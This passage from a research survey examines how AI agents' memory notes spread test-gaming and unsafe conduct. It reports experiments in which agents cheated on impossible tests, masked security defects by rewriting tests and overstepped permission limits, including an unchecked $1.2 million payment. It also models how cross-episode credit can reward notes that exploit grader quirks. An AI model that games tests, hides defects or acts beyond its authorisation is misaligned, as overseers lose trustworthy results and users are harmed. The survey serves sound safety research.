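Many agents cheated before seeing any other agent cheat. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that a submission is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Of the agents that worked alone with this sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. The sentence amounts to a note about the grader, because it implies that nothing beyond the visible tests will be checked. But it is true, mentions no exploit and would look harmless in a memory file. As with the file location in Wordle, the information came from the instructions, and agents might give less weight to a note.

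Disapproval of a cheat did not always stop agents from using it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat still contains a working method, so labelling a bad note as bad may be less effective than deleting it, though Vaid did not test deletion.

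In December 2026, the software developer Daine Mawer reported a very different result in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026). None of 200 Claude Code runs hard-coded the answer that a faulty test expected. The runs used Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and each started with a fresh copy of a small program that adds sales tax to prices. Two of the program's tests agreed on a rate of 15%, but a third expected a price of 100 to become 116. No single rate or rounding rule satisfied all three, so the only way to pass without changing the tests was to return 116 for that input. In some runs, the code already hard-coded the result for another price, with a comment saying that a reviewer had approved it.

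Only 80 of the 200 runs had the old hack in their code, so the evidence about copying is weaker than the headline number makes it look. None of those 80 runs copied the hack, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. None of them removed it either, so it was still there for the next agent to find. This doesn't mean the agents approved of it, since an agent repairing one failing test has little reason to change another line.

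The two results conflict less than they seem to from the numbers. Mawer used Claude models, and the only Claude model in Vaid's experiments did not cheat either. The difference in models alone could explain all of the disagreement. Mawer's explanation is that agents learn to cheat from what a system accepts. This fits the effect of Vaid's sentence about acceptance, but not the behaviour of Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the rules even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

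The precedents also differed. Vaid's agents saw working code for the test they had to pass, whereas Mawer's saw a hack for a different price and would have had to transfer the idea. Vaid's teams had a record with a verdict on every submission, while Mawer's agents had a comment in the code. Mawer also wrote the planted hack himself. In one of Vaid's comparisons, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats written by other agents, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats written by the experimenters. Running Mawer's test with GPT-5.6 Luna, or Vaid's with Haiku and Sonnet, would show how much of the difference is due to the model.

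Vaid also tested whether agents carry the habit to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. In another experiment, the first agent wrote notes, and a fresh agent attempted the second problem with only those notes from the earlier work. 39% of the fresh agents cheated when the note writer had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% when it had not.

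With 168 agents in each group, a gap of seven points could reflect anything from a slight decrease to an increase of about 17 points. The notes therefore passed on much less of the habit than the full conversation did, and possibly none of it. Special treatment of the faulty test would have worked on the second problem too, so the weaker effect can't be because the trick was useless there. The agents that wrote the notes may have left the cheat out or described it too narrowly to help. The models' weights were fixed throughout, so no training had rewarded the note writers for how well their successors scored.

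## Notes that lower the standard for success

A note can also lower the standard a later agent accepts as good enough. After reading it, the agent may stop working sooner or rewrite a failing test so that it passes. An agent that judges other work may grade it more leniently.

### Stopping early

In ALFWorld, an agent carries out household tasks by typing commands in a simulated home. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a stored rule that a task involving a lamp was over once the object stood beside the lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed, although it could solve the same task without any memory. A language model had derived the rule from the record of an earlier run, but that record contradicted it.

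The rule could not have raised the score, because ALFWorld checks the state of the simulated home, not the agent's assessment of its work. The same is true of any fixed grader the agent doesn't control. Suppose an agent's work would pass 50% of the time after 20 steps and 60% of the time after 40. A note that makes it stop after 20 steps halves the effort but lowers the pass rate by ten percentage points. Stopping sooner raises the score only if the later steps would have broken something that worked. In that case true success rises too, so the note is a skill note. The saved effort can still benefit the agent if training penalises long runs or many tasks share one time limit.

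Lee and colleagues also looked at 355 failures on tasks that their agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. A language model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a memory entry the agent had followed, most often because the entry was wrong. That figure includes all kinds of bad advice, not only advice to stop. Some of the other failures were probably due to chance, since the agent also failed 9.7% of the tasks it usually solved when the researchers reran it without memory.

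A grader that is a language model may be easier to satisfy with unfinished work. *OSReward* (2026) tested models as judges of agents that operate a computer. The most common error in every family of judges was accepting an incomplete task as a success, and the judges relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. With such a judge, a note that lowers the standard could raise the score, but the gain would come from the agent's claim of success, not from stopping early.

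Notes can also lead agents to skip checks. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang and colleagues had users ask for a routine chore, such as deleting a script, and add "you should prioritize speed here". The agents then wrote 575 notes, only 32 of which tied the request for speed to that chore. Later, in 50 simulated coding tasks, a slower, optional check would have revealed a serious problem. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without the check in 72% of runs with such a note, compared with less than 1% of runs without memory.

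### Ten repairs of outdated tests

For their main experiment on tests, Liang and colleagues gave agents a series of small maintenance jobs, usually ten. In each job, one test in a small Python project was failing. The function it tested was copied from another project, whose developers had since changed its behaviour, but the local test still expected the old behaviour. The agent could not edit the function, and the version history showed that the change was intentional, so updating the test was the right repair. The prompt did not suggest this repair and only asked the agent to find out why the test was failing and to handle it as it thought right.

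The agents kept a memory file and revised it from job to job. After ten repairs, the notes were skill notes for jobs like those ten. Opus 4.7 had written that the read-only file was the source of truth and that the next agent should "Fix the test to match solution's actual behavior." Sonnet 5 had recorded the same repair with the instruction to "apply every time you see this".

The researchers then wrote 50 reverse cases, in which the test was right and the function was a broken safeguard. The agent again could not edit the function. In one case, a function that sets how long to keep records returned 0 days for an unlisted type of record, although its documentation required 3,650. In 27 of the cases, the defect weakened access control, login sessions, encryption or network rules. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem.

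Liang and colleagues count a defect as masked if the agent's final version of the test no longer detects it. To measure this, they ran the final test beside the original function in a clean folder, with the usual ways of skipping a test switched off. Each later session started with the agent's own note, the full transcript of the ten repairs, or no memory. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent masked the defect.

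| Model | No memory | Full transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0 | 44.7 | 78.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 82.3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 76.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 41.2 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 masked 36% of the defects without memory and 96% with its own notes.

A transcript contains the evidence for each repair, including the history that showed the change was intentional. A note may contain only the procedure, which could explain why notes did much more damage than transcripts. But Sonnet 4.6 also masked far more defects after reading the transcripts, so having the evidence did not always prevent this.

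In 79% of the masked tests, the agent kept the original check and changed only the expected result to the faulty one. The same edit had been correct in the ten repairs. In another 20%, it changed the input so that the defect no longer showed. No Claude model deleted a test in these runs, so a developer who looked only for missing tests would have missed these changes.

One function was supposed to deny everything to users with an unknown role but gave them an administrator's rights. Agents with notes masked this defect in 33 of 60 runs, and 30 of the 33 edited tests required that an unknown role be able to delete things. If a programmer later fixed the function, the test would fail, making the fix look like a mistake.

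An agent can mask a defect in the test and still report it to the user. In one run with this function, Opus 4.7 rewrote the test "per our usual pattern" but also told the user about a real security bug. Anyone who read the message would learn of the bug, but it would not show up in an automatic check of the test results alone. The edit raises the score only if the grader runs the tests as the agent left them. If the grader restores the original tests first, it will still report a failure.

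The 600 runs in each cell of the last column are weaker evidence than they seem because they used only six notes per model. Opus 4.8 masked 8.0% of the defects after five repairs, 41.2% after ten and 17.8% after fifteen. More practice is unlikely to explain a rise followed by a fall, so the rate probably depends heavily on how the agent happened to word each note. Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent, masking 52% of the defects after one repair and at least 78% after five or more.

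Fable 5's low rate is partly due to a safety filter that ended 39% of its runs with notes. Liang and colleagues counted those runs as not masking. When they are excluded, the rate is 8.7%, still by far the lowest.

The cases also closely resembled the earlier jobs, with the same prompt, the same file names and another read-only function. An agent that recognised the pattern had some reason to expect another outdated test, though it could have read the documentation and seen that this test was correct.

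### Tests that no honest solution can pass

A second experiment used tasks that looked much less like the repairs. They came from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which took programming problems from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. In one version, a language model altered a single expected value, so a test that had required f(2) to be 4 now required 5. In the other, it added the new requirement and kept the old one, so the tests also contradicted each other. For the larger problems, which came from real software projects, the researchers confirmed that the original correct solution now failed.

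The prompt told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Passing meant breaking these instructions, so Zhong and colleagues treat the pass rate as a cheating rate. On the problems from real projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one value was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test's input, or that counted the test's calls to a function and returned a different answer on the second.

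The wording of the prompt made a large difference to how often GPT-5 cheated. On the contradictory versions of a set of smaller problems, it cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt asked it to pass all the tests, but 1% of the time with the strict prompt. On the problems from real projects, giving it a way to stop and ask for a person reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%. A note is also text in the prompt, so it could plausibly undo some of the effect of a strict instruction.

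Liang and colleagues tested this on 348 of the problems from real projects, all with contradictory tests. They kept the strict instruction and added the notes that agents had written during the ten legitimate repairs. Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%. The rate rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, all from between 28% and 30%. Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%.

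For Opus 4.8, the whole increase came from editing tests, which it did in 21% of runs without memory and 68% of runs with notes. This is consistent with the agents applying the repair they had written down.

In one run, Opus 4.8 at first decided that its notes were about a different kind of project and left the test alone. After the grader rejected its solution, the model concluded that the problem matched its notes after all and edited the test. It cheated on this problem in all six runs with notes and in one of six without memory. On another problem, Sonnet 5 cited ten earlier cases from its notes, dismissed the instruction not to modify tests as boilerplate, and deleted one of the contradictory checks.

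The sizes of these increases are uncertain because the researchers stopped each run after 300 messages and counted the stopped runs as honest. Among runs that finished, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 60% to 95%, Fable 5's from 22% to 34%, and Opus 4.7's only from 88% to 95%. These figures imply that Opus 4.7 finished about a third of its runs without notes and about half with them, so much of its apparent increase comes from runs that would otherwise have hit the limit. Comparing only finished runs can also mislead, because passing by cheating is one way to finish. Still, notes may have affected Fable 5 more than the headline figure suggests.

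Liang and colleagues emphasise that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory. That trend rests on four models, and Fable 5, which they describe as the strongest of the five, doesn't follow it. Newer Claude models may behave differently. On impossible coding tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 episodes and reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. Other models cheated in 264 episodes and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those. It isn't known whether notes about repairing tests would change the newer Claude models' behaviour.

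### How a rule loses its limits

The notes about tests were good advice in one situation and bad advice in another. Liang and colleagues define the error by comparing three sets of situations. If H is the earlier work, m the memory and π the agent that reads it, then:

- **sc(H)** contains the situations in which the preference or procedure learned from the earlier work is justified.
- **sc(m)** contains the situations that the memory covers as written.
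- **sc_π(m)** contains the situations in which the agent actually acts on the memory.

Write-time overgeneralisation happens when an agent records a broader rule than the earlier work justified, so sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). Read-time overgeneralisation happens when an agent applies a memory in a situation outside both sc(H) and sc(m), going beyond the memory's correct limits.

In the paper's minimal example, acting without checking first is right in one context, c₀, and harmful in every other. One note, m_full = (act, c₀), keeps this condition, and the other, m_gist = (act, ·), drops it. If an agent follows its note exactly, its rate of harmful actions is zero with m_full and P(x ≠ c₀) with m_gist, where x is the new context. For example, if c₀ is clearing out temporary files and 30 of the next 100 tasks are something else, the agent with m_gist does harm 30 times. If an agent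 with m_full also acts without checking in some of those 30 tasks, that is read-time overgeneralisation.

A raw transcript adds no broader rule, so any overgeneralisation from it must happen when the agent reads it. Sonnet 4.6's increase in masking from 11.0% to 44.7% with transcripts therefore comes from how it reads them. The further rise to 78.0% with notes is harder to attribute to writing or reading, because an agent can write too broad a note and then apply it even more broadly when reading it.

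*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes the same error with an accurate memory. The memory was that a user generally preferred a certain model because it was familiar and quick to configure. The agent treated this preference as the user's goal in a task that had its own clear criterion for success.

Liang and colleagues measured the scope of notes most directly in an experiment about permission. While an agent was doing a minor chore, the user told it to stop asking for confirmation. In one case, the chore was to delete some benchmark results, and Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session, the agent had to apply a payment configuration. With the note, it sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten runs. Without the note, it raised the problem every time.

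A language model judge rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than what the user had said. Across the simulated high-stakes tasks, these notes raised Sonnet 4.6's rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to between 66% and 81%. But notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest, so a developer who only read the notes would miss much of the danger.

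### When the judge reads the note

When an agent is the grader, leniency raises scores directly. Liang and colleagues tested how notes affect marking with two kinds of conversation. In one, a user described something painful, such as failing an exam, and asked for kindness. In the other, a user had suffered because earlier feedback had let errors through, and asked for rigour. Each agent wrote notes about the user and received them in later sessions before marking 1,000 solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The prompt presented each solution as the user's own work.

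The agents marked each proof as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, which the researchers scored from 0 to 3. On the 538 flawed proofs, notes from requests for kindness raised Opus 4.7's average mark by 0.18 and Opus 4.8's by 0.11. The other three Claude models showed no significant increase. If each changed mark moved by one point, an increase of 0.18 would mean that 18 more proofs per 100 were marked up than down.

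With notes from requests for rigour, all five models gave lower marks to the 462 stronger proofs, and the largest drop was 0.21, for Opus 4.8. All five also gave fully correct proofs significantly lower marks than they did without the notes.

The contrast was larger when agents commented on short arguments. Without memory, the models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With notes about rigour, Sonnet 5 did so for 65% and Opus 4.7 for 60%. Notes about kindness had a smaller effect on how many real errors the agents missed. For example, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of wrong mathematical solutions, up from 22%. One reason may be that about 92% of the notes about rigour contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with about 48% of those about kindness.

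Someone who has just failed an exam may well want gentler comments, and it's useful for an agent to remember that, but it shouldn't affect whether the agent judges a proof correct. In one published example, Opus 4.7 had a note from such a conversation and confirmed that 66/1326 equals 12/221, when it equals 11/221. Nine of ten notes led it to miss the error, compared with two misses in ten runs without memory.

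These agents favoured a user, not another agent. For a working agent's notes to raise its successors' scores in this way, the judge would have to read them. This could happen in some systems. In a coding system that Anthropic developed, one Claude agent wrote the software and another evaluated it. Before each stage, they exchanged files until they agreed on what "done" meant, and for one stage the list had 27 criteria. If the working agent persuaded the evaluator to accept weaker criteria, the file would lower the standard for the evaluation. Anthropic doesn't report that this happened, and found that the evaluator kept the work close to the specification, though only after several rounds of tuning. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, convinced itself they were minor and approved the work.

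A note can sway judges even when they can check the facts. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judge models tools to inspect an agent's finished work, such as the database it had changed. They then added a one-sentence false claim that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judge had got right without it. The two Claude judges usually investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

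A working agent's note would probably have less influence than that. The effect was smaller when Brown and colleagues attributed the claim to an earlier AI judge, and about half as large when they placed it within the record of the agent's work. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure also overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success, so the claims that would raise an agent's score were usually less effective. This fits the stronger effect of notes about rigour. On the fifth dataset, a set of repairs to real software, claims of success had more effect.

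A note could also influence a judge without mentioning the quality of the work. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three judges what would happen to the model they were assessing. When DeepSeek-R1 was told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users, the share of a set of subtly harmful answers that it rated unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning found no mention of these consequences.

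That drop is the largest among many comparisons, and the general pattern is weaker than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They report that judges became more lenient in 58 of 72 comparisons, but this count includes comparisons with no change. Their significance test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, although the same answers appear in several of them.

### Notes written without a reward

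Liang and colleagues' experiments did not reward the agents for lowering a later standard, since the models' weights were fixed and no later score counted towards a reward for writing the notes. The tests passed after each of the ten repairs, which may have encouraged the agents to record what they had done, but those repairs were correct. The resulting notes still made later agents mask defects and cheat. So finding such notes in an agent's memory is not, by itself, evidence that training rewarded the agent for writing them.

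These notes may have a simpler explanation. The researchers reminded the agents to keep notes that would help in future sessions, and after ten nearly identical jobs, a helpful assistant would naturally write a short general rule. This doesn't rule out an incentive from the models' earlier training, which the experiments did not examine. Testing for such an incentive would require comparing, for example, the notes a model writes before and after training in which later scores count.

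Five of the six models came from Anthropic. The sixth, GPT-5.6, gave no usable result on the impossible tasks because it declined to finish more than 96% of the runs. It also wrote narrower notes about permission, with only 15% stating a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. Its notes still led to more unsafe actions. Other companies' models may differ in how they write and follow notes.

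The researchers also scripted the first conversations, built the 50 broken safeguards, and chose later tasks where the remembered procedure would be wrong. Each note loaded automatically, but a real agent might have to find it among many others. The masking rates therefore measure how agents respond when a correct test looks like an outdated one, not how often that happens. In a project where nearly every failing test is outdated, the same note would save a lot of work and rarely hide a defect.

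## When a note's later effect counts towards the writer's reward

Some developers use cross-episode credit, which counts the score of a later episode towards the reward for actions in an earlier one, including writing notes. They usually want agents to explore first or leave useful notes. But a note that makes a later task easier to score without making it easier to do can earn this credit too.

### The writer's return

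Suppose an agent finishes a task and may then write a note, which a fresh instance reads before attempting another task. The writer's return is the quantity that training tries to increase:

**G = S₁ − c + w × S₂**

S₁ is the writer's score and S₂ is the later instance's score. The weight w sets how much the later score counts, and c is the reward lost by writing, which is zero if the agent writes nothing. The loss can come from an explicit penalty on long notes or from time the agent could have spent on its own task.

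Many developers train agents with a policy gradient, a method that makes an action more likely when the return was higher than usual and less likely when it was lower. Let q be the probability that the agent writes the note, and D the average amount by which the note raises the later score. Writing changes the average return by wD − c, provided it happens too late to affect S₁. The policy gradient then shifts the log-odds of writing in proportion to

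**q(1 − q)(wD − c)**

If w is zero, only c is left in the formula. Training then makes notes rarer, or has no consistent effect on them if c is also zero. It may still reinforce a note by chance if the agent wrote it in an episode that went well, but this averages out over many episodes. The formula doesn't cover other ways that training can favour notes when w is zero. If w is positive, training makes the note more likely whenever w is greater than c/D.

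Neither formula includes true success. If a skill note and a note about a grader quirk take the same effort to write and raise the later score by the same amount, the policy gradient reinforces both equally. The training reward in *SimHack* (2026) can also be the same for a correct solution and a hack. A program earns 0.5 if it compiles and 3 more if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the model can exploit, for a full reward of 3.5. The experiment didn't involve notes, but if S₂ were calculated this way, a note could earn credit by helping with either a correct solution or a hack.

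*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes the general problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's future inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it drives away the readers who are hard to predict. A note likewise changes what a later instance has in its prompt.

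Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour. A positive w reveals the incentive to write notes that raise later scores. This can be good. They give the example of a collision alarm that changes its own future data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. The change a skill note makes to later tasks is welcome in the same way.

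### When the quirk note wins

Suppose the later agent succeeds at 40% of its tasks without a note, and the grader passes all correct work. A skill note raises true success to 60%. A quirk note leaves true success at 40% but causes the grader to pass 70% of the failures, so the score is 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.82. A stored answer always works when a task repeats and never helps otherwise. If a share r of later tasks repeat, the score is r + 0.4(1 − r). Each note carries a penalty of 0.02.

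| Note | Later score | True success on new tasks | Worth writing once w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | – |
| Skill note | 60% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Quirk note | 82% | 40% | 0.048 |
| Stored answer, r = 0.2 | 52% | 40% | 0.17 |
| Stored answer, r = 0.5 | 70% | 40% | 0.067 |

The stored answer beats the skill note when more than a third of the tasks repeat, and it beats the quirk note when more than 70% do. The quirk note beats the skill note at every positive w. When w is between 0.048 and 0.10, the quirk note is the only one of the two worth writing, so a developer who chose a small weight out of caution could encourage only the quirk note. These break-even values fall as more instances read the note. If ten later instances read it and each of their scores has weight w, the values are a tenth as large.

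An agent can also write down both the skill and the quirk. The later instance then completes 60% of its tasks correctly and gets 70% of the rest past the grader, for a score of 88%. Adding the quirk to a skill note raises the score by 28 points, but adding the skill to a quirk note raises it by only 6. If each addition reduces the writer's reward by 0.02, an agent that already records the quirk gains nothing from recording the skill too until w exceeds 0.33. So a weak grader also reduces the reward for honest notes.

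These results depend on what share of failures the quirk can rescue. The skill note does better when that share is below a third. *Maco-RL* describes an early training run in which agents used leaked solutions in 12.33% of all attempts in one coding environment and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. They found these solutions in build folders, copies of the source code and package caches. Those two figures imply that the leaks rescued at most about 15% of the attempts that would otherwise have failed. The percentage could be much higher if agents had a shared note about where to look.

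The example also leaves out what the agent tends to write before training begins. Suppose an agent writes a skill note half the time, a quirk note 1% of the time and otherwise nothing, and w is 0.6. The policy gradient at first reinforces the skill note about thirteen times as strongly as the quirk note, because the agent rarely writes the quirk note. The quirk note still has the higher return, and training would eventually favour it if the agent kept writing it. But in a real run, the agent might stop writing quirk notes before training had reinforced them much, or the run might end first.

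### Three systems that credit the writer

Several research groups have built training systems that credit an agent's actions in one episode for their effects in later ones. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer, which trains an agent over several attempts at one task. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, in which an agent saves pieces of code for its next task. *Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to take notes on long texts and rewards it when another model can answer questions using the notes.

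| System | What resets | What repeats | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMer, by Jiang and colleagues | The environment, before each attempt; the notes, before each new task | The whole task, for up to three attempts | The environment's own signal of success |
| SAGE, by Wang and colleagues | The library of saved code, before each pair of tasks | The type of request, with a different simulated user | A hand-written program that checks the final state of the apps |
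| Mem-α, by Wang and colleagues | The memory, before each new collection of text | Only the text's content, in questions about it | A comparison with reference answers |

### Three attempts at one task

As in Reflexion, LaMer's agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt. The next attempt starts from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the prompt. The trial ends at the first success. Training credits an action in the first attempt with that attempt's return, plus 0.6 times the return of the second and 0.36 times the return of the third. It also gives each reflection the reward from the next attempt.

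Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two puzzle games and a simulated online shop. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with LaMer and with the strongest of their ordinary training methods, which rewarded each attempt separately.

| Environment | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
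| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer's agent did worse on the first attempt and much better by the third. The return formula predicts this when w is positive, because gains on the next attempt can make up for the score the agent loses while gathering information.

The whole task repeats, so r is 1, the most favourable case for stored answers. But the trial ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so its reflections can't contain an answer that has already worked, though they can contain part of one, such as the position of a mine. That fact would be useless on another board, but Jiang and colleagues want agents to solve each board within three attempts, so for their purposes it contributes to true success.

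Reflections seem to contain more than such facts. Agents whose memory held only reflections solved 56.4% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 34.8% for agents that saw only transcripts of their earlier attempts. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid and can see everything from the start, so there are no hidden facts to record. The reflections may have contained better plans, or merely ruled out some moves on that puzzle.

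LaMer's agent also did better on new kinds of task. In ALFWorld, the simulated home, the researchers trained agents on four types of chore and tested them on two others. LaMer's agent completed 81.0% of one type and 50.2% of the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% after ordinary training. This is evidence that the agent learned a general way of exploring and reflecting. It doesn't show that any single note helped with more than one task, because the agent wrote new reflections each time.

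LaMer is unlikely to produce many notes about grader quirks. The games' own rules determine whether the agent has won, and Jiang and colleagues don't report any way around them.

### Code for the next user

SAGE's tasks come from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The tasks come in groups of three, with similar instructions but different users. In one published example, the agent first had to message the user's parents and siblings who had no account with Venmo, a payment app. It wrote and saved five functions, including one that logs in to the phone app and one that checks who has a Venmo account. The next task concerned another user's siblings and roommates, and the agent completed it by calling all five functions.

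The writer gets its own score, plus a bonus of 1 if both tasks succeed and the second agent uses a function the writer saved. In the return formula, w is 1 when the writer succeeds and 0 when it fails. The second agent also gets a bonus of 1 for succeeding with a saved function, which encourages reuse.

A stored password or email address would be useless here because the user changes, and the prompt tells agents to use parameters instead of fixed values. The choice of tasks and the instructions therefore both discourage storing answers, even though the bonus doesn't distinguish stored answers from skills.

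The bonus has a different weakness, because the writer can earn it even when the saved function made no difference. Suppose the second agent would succeed 70% of the time with or without the function. The average change in score is zero, so the function would earn the writer nothing on average under the return formula. Under SAGE's rule, it would earn the writer an average of up to 0.7, depending on how often the second agent calls it.

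Wang and colleagues compared this rule with one that rewarded each agent only for its own outcome, which amounts to setting w to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct under each rule and measured how many individual tasks it completed and how many groups of three it completed in full.

| Training and test conditions | Single tasks | Whole groups |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for reuse | 72.0% | 60.7% |
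| Own outcome only | 69.8% | 55.4% |
| Bonus for reuse, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% |

The bonus helped a little with single tasks and more with whole groups of tasks. The reported averages come from three test runs of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

In the last row, the agent worked without its saved functions. It completed almost as many single tasks but needed 16.0 steps on average instead of 12.1. The functions therefore mainly saved steps and made success more consistent within a group. They look like modest skill notes, and nothing in the results suggests that they fooled the grader.

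Agents trained with the bonus built larger libraries and used saved functions more often, but the success rate of those uses was about the same as without the bonus. Wang and colleagues also tried a bonus for completing both tasks whether or not the second used a saved function. This led to less reuse than training on outcomes alone, perhaps because early in training most of the successes that earned the bonus didn't involve saved code.

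For longer series of tasks, SAGE's rule counts only whether at least one later success used the function, so a function that works once earns the writer as much reward as one that works ten times. This reduces the advantage a quirk note would get from applying to many tasks, but it also reduces the reward for a widely useful skill.

### Training only the note-taker

In Mem-α, the writer has no other task, so S₁ drops out of the formula. The writer reads a text in pieces and can add, change or delete entries in its memory. Afterwards, a fixed search method picks entries for each question, and a model that doesn't change during training answers from them. The writer's reward increases with the share of correct answers and decreases with the length of the memory relative to the text. It also includes points for correctly formatted commands and for entries that another language model judges to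 be valid.

The length penalty works like c in the return formula. If the text has 30,000 tokens (a token is roughly a short word), every 300 tokens of notes reduce the writer's reward by one hundredth of the weight the developer gives to brevity.

This system is meant to store answers, as a help desk's memory is. The writer doesn't see the questions while it takes notes, so it can't save only the answers to those questions. It could still learn to write in ways that raise the grader's scores, for example by phrasing entries in the style of the reference answers, and the judge of the entries might not penalize this.

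The best evidence that such training can teach real skill comes from *MemLife* (2026), which applies it to memories of long videos from wearable cameras. Training only the model that wrote the notes, and not the one that read them, improved accuracy on a separate benchmark. Training the reader raised accuracy on the original kind of question but not on that benchmark. When rewarded only for accuracy, the reader learned to answer after a single search, which helped on familiar questions and hurt on the others.

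Other designs leave more room for score-only notes. In *Skill-R1* (2026), a system repeatedly revises written instructions for a single task and keeps a record of earlier attempts and their checked results. The instructions are meant to be reusable, but if the task never changes, a stored answer would score at least as well as any method.

*Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) describes a writer that starts from eight copies of the same memory and adds to each one separately. The copy that leads to the best exam result becomes the starting point for the next part of the text. A note that raises the result is therefore more likely to be kept, and the writer becomes more likely to produce similar notes in future. If the exam had a weakness, a note that exploited it could stay in the memory and earn credit again.

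*CMI-Mem* (2026) reduces the reward when a writer saves the same content repeatedly, to prevent it from exploiting repetition. The developers evidently thought entries could earn reward without being useful, but the penalty doesn't prove that the writer ever produced such entries.

### Which note gets the credit

A later score usually depends on many notes, and on whether the reader found and understood them. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* points out that a wrong answer may mean the writer left something out, worded it badly or kept an outdated fact, but it may also be caused by a failure in the search or the reader. Notes that no question covers get no feedback.

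The simplest solution is to give every episode the same credit. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) does this for agents that work through a long task in several episodes with a shared memory, so episodes that only gather facts get as much credit as the one that produces the answer. The agents' success rate rose from 20.4% to 41.6% after they learned from worked examples, and then to 42.8% after reinforcement learning. The gain from reinforcement learning was small, so it is weak evidence that the credit taught the agents much about note-taking.

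The useful entries should still stand out with enough episodes, but smaller effects take more episodes to detect. In the worked example, it would take about 48 episodes with the skill note and 48 without it before the 20-point difference was twice its standard error. For the quirk note's 42-point difference, about nine of each would be enough. So the quirk note receives more credit on average, and more reliably.

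A more precise rule could make this worse if it tracked only use. *Don't Lose the Thread* suggests crediting each episode by how heavily later ones rely on the facts it recorded. A note that lets an agent skip the work would probably do well by that measure. *MemQ* (2026) passes some of the credit for a later result back to the older memories from which an agent derived a newer one. It adjusts the estimated value of each entry, not the model that wrote it. If an agent turned a workaround for one test into a general rule about the grader, passing later tests could raise the estimated value of both.

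*All-in-One Memory* (2026) avoids part of the problem by training a second model to reward each step for finding or saving evidence needed for the answer. A grader quirk isn't evidence, so a note about one would earn nothing from this part of the reward. But the developer must know in advance which passages contain the evidence, which is possible for questions about a text but much harder for a programming task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, lists credit for storing information as an open problem, because the benefit can come much further ahead than current methods look.

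### No direct test so far

No published experiment seems to show that rewarding agents for a note's effect on later episodes makes them write notes that raise scores without helping with the tasks. The argument that it would rests on the return formula and on evidence that agents exploit weak graders to raise their own scores.

The closest experiment is in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). They trained four small models on hard programming problems with a grader that a program could trick, for example by ending the test run early and reporting success. A stricter grader, which did not affect the reward, checked which passes were real. All four models learned to cheat. The researchers then let two of them share work with models that had not had this training.

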